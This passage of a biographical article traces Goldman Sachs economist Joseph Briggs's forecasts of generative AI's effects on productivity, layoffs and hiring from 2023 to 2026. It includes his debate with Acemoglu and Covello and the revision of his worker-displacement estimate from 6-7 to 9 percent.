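AI was only part of Briggs's job, and he and Kodnani also co-wrote the bank's general outlook for 2024 with Hatzius and other colleagues. But people invited him to talk about AI. On 2 November 2023 he recorded a podcast with Schnurr and Reid (2023) on what the technology would do to jobs, productivity and financial markets. That month he also prepared slides for the Society of Professional Economists in Britain, *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (Briggs, 2023). The slides begin with the March estimates, go through the reasons for a smaller effect, and end with "moderate upside to potential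 growth".

Briggs also spoke to non-economists. He gave a presentation at an evening question-and-answer session at Marietta College on 26 February 2024 and repeated it the next day at a lunch of the local Economic Roundtable. Its title, "The Enormous Economic Potential of Generative AI", came almost word for word from the March report, though by then the bank was forecasting only a 0.4 point boost ten years later. Aspen Ideas, which runs a festival of public talks, also lists him as a speaker but gives no date or topic. Goldman also had him address general audiences, for instance in a short video about AI and jobs.

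### The April 2024 review

A year after the first report, Goldman's economists found that AI investment was running ahead of its forecast. Boughedda (2024) reported that semiconductor companies' revenues had risen by more than 50 percent since early 2023, and analysts' revised revenue forecasts implied an extra $250 billion a year of spending on AI hardware through 2025. That was more than the $200 billion Briggs and Kodnani had expected for all AI investment.

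Adoption was much slower. Fewer than 5 percent of American companies used generative AI in regular production, far below the 50 percent adoption that had preceded earlier productivity booms. In an interview with Goldman Sachs, Briggs, by then co-leader of the global team, said other companies were holding back because their executives knew too little about AI, worried about privacy and security, and feared spending too much on an early version. Studies of companies that did use it found an average productivity gain of about 25 percent. He took this as a good sign for the long run, although early adopters are likely to be the companies with the most to gain.

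AI had done little to the job market because so few companies were using it. Companies had blamed it for fewer than 20,000 layoffs, less than 0.1 percent of all departures from jobs. Unemployment had moved in almost the same way in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Briggs thought the net effect on employment was probably slightly positive, because employers were advertising for people with AI skills.

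He left the growth forecast unchanged, explaining that it assumed no boost before 2027. This is consistent, but it means the review could not show whether the forecast was right. Goldman had predicted a weak year for adoption, but someone who expected AI to achieve very little would have predicted the same.

### The debate with Acemoglu and Covello

In June 2024 Goldman published arguments against its own forecast in *Gen AI*, an issue of its "Top of Mind" series. Nathan and Grimberg (2024) asked whether the roughly $1 trillion that companies were about to spend on AI would ever pay off. They interviewed Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, who both had doubts. Briggs wrote a reply to Acemoglu.

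Acemoglu's method resembles Goldman's. He started with an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of work tasks. Based on a study of computer vision, he estimated that 23 percent of these would be worth automating within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Two experiments with generative AI had found average labor cost savings of 27 percent. After adjusting for labor's share of production costs, he calculated a gain of at most 0.66 percent in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. He lowered this to 0.53 percent because some tasks are harder for AI to learn.

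| | Acemoglu | Briggs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 25% |
| Tasks automated | 4.6% within ten years | 25% after full adoption |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.53% | 9.2% |
| Gain in GDP over about ten years | 0.9% | 6.1% |

Briggs got 9.2 percent by multiplying his 15 percent gain in labor productivity by labor's share of output, 62 percent. He compared it with Acemoglu's 0.53 percent as if both applied to the next decade, but the 15 percent assumes widespread adoption, which he did not expect so soon. The GDP figures are a fairer comparison, and they put Briggs's estimate at about seven times Acemoglu's instead of 17 times.

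About half of the gap between the total factor productivity estimates comes from one assumption, that within ten years companies will automate only the tasks AI can do more cheaply than people. Briggs was "very sympathetic" to this and agreed that AI might not be cheaper for many tasks by then. But he expected it to be eventually, since new technologies usually get cheaper and automating exposed tasks could save several thousand dollars per worker per year. Acemoglu also thought they disagreed more about timing than about what AI could ultimately do. Acemoglu's 23 percent figure is a weak point because it comes from computer vision systems, which may have quite different costs from language models.

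The two disagreed more deeply about new work. Acemoglu's estimate covers only existing tasks that people do more cheaply with AI. Briggs also counted displaced workers who move to new occupations, and new tasks for those who stay. He cited research by the MIT economist David Autor and coauthors, which found that 60 percent of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. When Nathan asked Acemoglu about the same finding, he said it was "not a law of nature" and depended on which technologies people chose to build.

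The historical record is less favorable to Briggs than he implied in his reply. In the March 2023 report, he and Kodnani cited work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo showing that automation and new tasks roughly balanced until about 1980, but that automation has since displaced workers faster than new tasks have employed them. They concluded that AI might reduce the demand for labor at first, but Briggs did not mention this in 2024.

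Covello objected to AI's cost, asking, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" He argued that the internet had been cheap from the start, which let Amazon undercut bookshops at once, while AI was an expensive way to replace low-paid work. Goldman's analysts had found that AI could update their company models faster than a person, but at six times the cost. He doubted that prices would fall far, because Nvidia had no real competitor in AI chips. He also thought the models of early 2024 performed badly even at basic summaries.

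Briggs's argument about falling costs applies to both critics, though he did not answer Covello by name. Kash Rangan, who covers software companies for Goldman, replied more directly that the equivalent of a $64,000 server from 1997 cost a fiftieth as much within three years. Covello called the idea that technology starts out expensive and then becomes cheap "revisionist history". Even so, he advised investors to hold on to chipmakers and utilities, because bubbles can take a long time to burst.

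## Leading global economics and revising the AI jobs forecast, 2025 and 2026

Briggs was co-leader of the global economics team by April 2024, but Goldman has been inconsistent about whether he shares the job. The transcript of a February 2025 podcast, Goldman Sachs' *Tariffs* (2025), lists him as "Co-head", while the transcript of a July podcast, Goldman Sachs' *AI’s Impact on Employment* (2025), lists him as "Head". Two weeks later, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) stated that he "co-leads" the team, and Goldman Sachs still used that wording in March 2026. "Head" is therefore probably shorthand and not a promotion. None of these sources names the other leader.

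The job covers much more than AI. In the February 2025 podcast, Briggs estimated that raising the average US tariff by about 5 percentage points would slow American growth by a quarter of a point. He expected core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to end the year at 2.6 percent instead of 2.1, and China to lose about 0.7 points of growth. In Europe, he worried less about the tariffs themselves than about exporters delaying hiring and investment until they knew what the tariffs would be. A year later, Briggs, Peters and Dong (2026) estimated in *Global Economic Impacts of the War in Iran* that the rise in oil prices to around $80 a barrel would add 0.2 points to global inflation and take 0.1 points off growth.

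He also talks to the bank's clients and to the colleagues who deal with them. The newsletter consumerspec published extracts from his conversation with Tony Pasquariello, who runs Goldman's business with hedge funds, in *Key Quotes from Goldman 'The Breaks Of The Game' Conversations*. They spoke soon after the 2026 tax season. Briggs thought $140 billion in tax refunds had kept consumers spending despite higher energy prices, and that spending would slow now that the money had run out. Real incomes were already 1.1 percent lower than a year before. He expected unemployment to end the year at 4.6 percent and the Fed to cut interest rates in December and again in March. AI investment, adoption and jobs took up 70 percent of the team's conversations with clients.

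### The 2025 estimate

Sarah Dong, another economist at the bank, became Briggs's regular coauthor on AI and jobs. Both had worked on *Macro Outlook 2025* by Hatzius, Wilson and colleagues (2024). In August 2025 Briggs and Dong estimated that 6 to 7 percent of American workers would lose their current jobs to AI once companies had widely adopted it. The estimate included workers who would later find other jobs. Under different assumptions it ranged from 3 to 14 percent.

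Briggs said on the July podcast that the team's productivity forecasts had always assumed a rate of 6 to 7 percent, and that the team had spent several weeks recalculating it and reached roughly the same answer. The host, Allison Nathan, said some people thought the rate was too low.

The economists assessed more than 800 occupations to judge which jobs were most at risk. They considered how repetitive the work was, how serious a mistake would be, how closely the tasks depended on one another, and how the value of the tasks AI could do compared with the worker's pay. They rated programmers, accountants, legal assistants and customer service representatives as most vulnerable, and air traffic controllers, chief executives, pharmacists and clergy as among the safest.

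Briggs and Dong also calculated that only 2.5 percent of employment would be at risk if companies everywhere adopted existing uses of AI and cut jobs in proportion to the efficiency gains. More than half of their main estimate therefore depended on things companies were not yet doing with AI.

Most displaced workers would find other jobs, so the effect on unemployment depends on how fast the displacement happens. In the past, when technology raised productivity by 1 percentage point, unemployment rose by about 0.3 points over the following year, and the effect was gone after two. Goldman's 15 percent gain, spread over ten years, is about 1.4 percent a year, which gives

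1.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.4 points

or close to the half point that Goldman Sachs published.

On the podcast Briggs compared a slow transition with a fast one. Displacing 7 percent of workers over 10 to 15 years would add about half a point to unemployment, or slightly less. Doing it in one to three years would add 2 to 2.5 points, enough to hurt consumer spending and GDP. A rough check, which is not Goldman's method, is to suppose that each displaced worker needs a year to find a new job. The rise in unemployment then equals the share of workers displaced each year:

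7 percent / 3 years ≈ 2.3 points

7 percent / 15 years ≈ 0.5 points

Both results agree with Briggs's figures, but the first agrees only if the transition takes three years. If 7 percent of workers lost their jobs within one year and took as long to find new ones, unemployment would rise by much more than 2.5 points.

### From 7 to 9 percent

Briggs and Dong kept the estimate of 6 to 7 percent in a January 2026 paper, "How Concerned Should We Be About a Job Apocalypse?" Fortune (2026) summed up their answer as "Quite, but not too much". Briggs used the same estimate in March and again in the talk with Pasquariello. But in a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded in June, he put the figure at around 9 percent, or 15 million workers over ten years. On 22 October he published another version of the forecast, estimating that up to 9 percent of workers would be displaced and that slower hiring would reduce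 employment by another 3 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Date | Workers displaced | Rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 6–7% (range 3–14%) | About 0.5 points |
| March 2026 | 6–7% | 0.6 points if spread over ten years |
| June 2026 | About 9%, or 15 million | Less than 1 point in any year |
| October 2026 | Up to 9%, plus a 3% drag from slower hiring | Larger if a recession comes |

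The 15 percent productivity gain stayed the same throughout. In both January and June, Briggs described the displacement figure as that gain multiplied by a historical relationship between productivity and job loss, so it must be the relationship that changed. Taking the middle of the earlier range, the share of workers displaced for each percentage point of productivity went from

6.5 / 15 ≈ 0.43

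to

9 / 15 = 0.60

which is an increase of about 40 percent. Briggs does not seem to have explained it publicly. He may have used different historical data, or counted more kinds of job change as displacement. Lichtenberg pointed out that in June Briggs spoke of workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", while in October he called them displaced. That probably means little, since he used both terms in the June interview.

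The new figure is well within the range that he and Dong gave in 2025. The 3 percent is a more substantial addition. It covers jobs that employers never fill. Leaving them unfilled hurts people looking for work, especially for their first job, even if no one is laid off. If 15 million workers are 9 percent of the total, 3 percent is about 5 million jobs.

### Waiting for a recession

The increase in unemployment stays below one point only if the job losses are spread fairly evenly over ten years. Briggs had doubts about this as early as July 2025, when he said on the podcast that companies in a downturn often cut routine jobs they already expected to automate within a few years. A recession could therefore concentrate much of the displacement in a short period. That October, his colleagues David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, on the US economics team, also warned that AI's full effect on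 jobs might not appear until a recession.

In October 2026 Briggs published evidence for the idea. He first looked at the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries, machine operators and mechanics. The share held steady while the economy grew but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and it never returned to its earlier level.

He found a similar pattern across industries. When technology raised productivity, unemployment rose by an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points if the national unemployment rate was already rising. If he measured this on the same scale as the usual 0.3-point increase, the effect is a third to two-thirds larger in a downturn.

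Finally, he examined 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. For every percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in these occupations fell by an extra 4 percent over five years. If that relationship holds for larger increases, a recession that raised unemployment by 3 points would make their employment fall by about an extra 12 percent.

Recessions also destroy factory and office jobs for reasons unrelated to automation, so the drops alone are weak evidence that automation caused them. The routine jobs' failure to return is stronger evidence, because companies normally rehire after an ordinary recession. Still, the pattern comes from only four recessions. Technology is known to have disrupted the 25 occupations, so they can help show when such losses happen but not how many jobs AI will eliminate.

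For an investor, the main consequence is that AI could make the next recession worse. Briggs wrote that job losses from AI "could well amplify the broader business cycle". However, Goldman was not predicting a recession. For 2027, it forecast growth of 2.4 percent and another year of few layoffs and little hiring before AI began to matter more, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*.

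### Layoffs and hiring so far

Briggs and Dong also write the bank's AI Adoption Tracker, a regular report on investment, adoption and jobs. In the 1 December 2026 edition, they counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That three-and-a-half-year total is about an eighth of the roughly 1.6 million people American employers lay off in an ordinary month. In October, companies blamed AI for only around 1,200 layoffs.

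The count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI. It leaves out vacancies that employers never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. It could include cuts that companies would have made anyway and found convenient to blame on AI.

Construction has gained from AI. Briggs and Dong estimated that employment in the kinds of construction needed for data centers was 319,000 above trend. That figure is hard to compare with the layoffs because it is an estimate relative to a trend and many of the jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

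The team's estimates of the effect on hiring are more useful for judging the forecast. In June, Briggs put the drag on US job growth at 10,000 to 15,000 a month across industries where AI was already in use, such as tech, management consulting and graphic design. The forecast of 15 million people displaced over ten years works out to an average of 125,000 a month. The current drag is roughly a tenth of that, though the comparison is inexact because the drag is a net effect and the forecast counts everyone who loses a job. Briggs expects the drag to grow as more companies adopt AI.

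In August 2025, Briggs and Dong found no significant relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its job growth, unemployment, layoffs or pay. By December 2026, they had found a significant relationship across industries, with higher AI adoption associated with weaker job growth and higher unemployment. Over the same period, the share of American businesses using AI rose from about 9 to 25 percent. Part of that rise is artificial, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any part of a business instead of only in producing goods and services.

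Call centers are the clearest case. Their employment was 39 percent below trend in the United States, 33 percent below in Canada and 27 percent below in Germany, according to an August 2026 Goldman report summarized in PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026). PYMNTS names no authors for the report, so Briggs's role in it is uncertain. He told Pasquariello that call centers were an exception and that most exposed occupations were still growing slowly. Lawyers were also highly exposed, but their numbers were growing at the fastest pace in years.

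Unemployment among people aged 20 to 30 in tech occupations rose by almost 3 percentage points in the first part of 2025, far more than for other workers their age. Briggs thought people often blamed AI too much for graduates' troubles, since hiring was weak in nearly every industry, but he made an exception for tech.

### Whether new jobs will replace the old ones

Briggs expects large job losses but no permanent fall in employment. When Nathan asked him in June 2026 whether many people would end up without work, he answered, "Yeah, definitely not."

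His argument begins with the amount of turnover in the American labor market. Employers create around 30 million jobs a year and eliminate about 29 million. If AI sped up job creation by 5 percent, the extra jobs would come to

0.05 × 30 million = 1.5 million a year

or 15 million in ten years, the same as the number of workers he expects AI to displace. Five percent sounds small, but a lot depends on it. The economy normally adds only about a million jobs a year on balance, so losing an extra 1.5 million without any increase in job creation would make total employment shrink.

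As evidence that the increase will come, Briggs notes that technology accounted for about 85 percent of job growth over the past 80 years. That figure is based on the same finding about occupations created since 1940 that he cited against Acemoglu in 2024. He expects new jobs for people with AI skills, new specialties in fields such as medicine, and more spending by richer customers on services that have little to do with technology. About a million Americans already work in pet care, nail salon, tutoring and athletic coaching jobs that emerged over the past 30 years.

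On the same podcast, Acemoglu expected AI to cause a net loss of less than 2 to 4 percent of jobs within five years. Briggs's 9 percent isn't directly comparable because it is a gross figure that includes people who soon find other work. Briggs expects more disruption than Acemoglu does, but he also expects new jobs to replace all the lost ones.

Acemoglu mainly objected that an 80-year average hides the shift around 1980, after which automation mostly outpaced new work. Employment among men without a college degree has fallen considerably since then. If AI only did the same to office work, it would produce the limited job losses he expects. He thought losses could be larger over 10 to 15 years if companies kept investing in AI that replaces workers rather than helping them. A breakthrough in robotics would expose far more jobs to automation, because about half the work in the American economy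 is physical.

Neil Thompson, another MIT researcher on the podcast, doubted that AI would displace workers as fast as its abilities suggested. Even when AI can do a task, a company has to give the system all the information it needs, which may include private records, and the result has to be cheaper than paying a person. Thompson expected that large companies would manage this long before small ones and that some tasks would never be worth automating.

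He also argued that automating part of a job can affect workers in opposite ways. Satellite navigation took over the hardest part of driving a taxi, which was knowing the streets. More people could then do the job, so the number of drivers grew and their pay fell. Spell checkers took over the easiest part of proofreading. The remaining work demanded more skill, and there were fewer proofreaders, but they earned more. A displacement rate doesn't capture either change in pay. Thompson thought it was too early to know how AI would affect the total number of jobs.

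Acemoglu's objection is the more serious one for Briggs, because the decades since 1980 are the closest guide to the present. Briggs's own findings on recessions make the timing worse, because he expects automation to speed up in downturns, when employers create fewer jobs. He accepts part of this point, and considers it an open question whether new jobs will appear fast enough to offset the losses in the short term.

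### Artificial general intelligence

All of these estimates leave out artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. Briggs called this "the biggest caveat" in July 2025 and said he should always mention it. If AI sped up innovation as well as automating existing work, he expected it to raise productivity much more and replace more workers. He had no strong view on how close AGI was and didn't know how realistic this scenario was.

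He also acknowledged that there are only a few comparable technologies in history, chiefly electricity and computers, and that this calls for humility. That limitation applies to his main estimates as well as the extreme case. In January 2026 Briggs and Dong still estimated that AI could automate 25 percent of American work hours, the same share as in March 2023, although AI systems had become far more capable. According to the 2023 report, the productivity gain would roughly double if AI could handle much harder tasks, yet Briggs has kept the 15 percent figure.

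Briggs's comments on AI are about growth, jobs, investment and what they mean for interest rates and markets. He does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or AI regulation.
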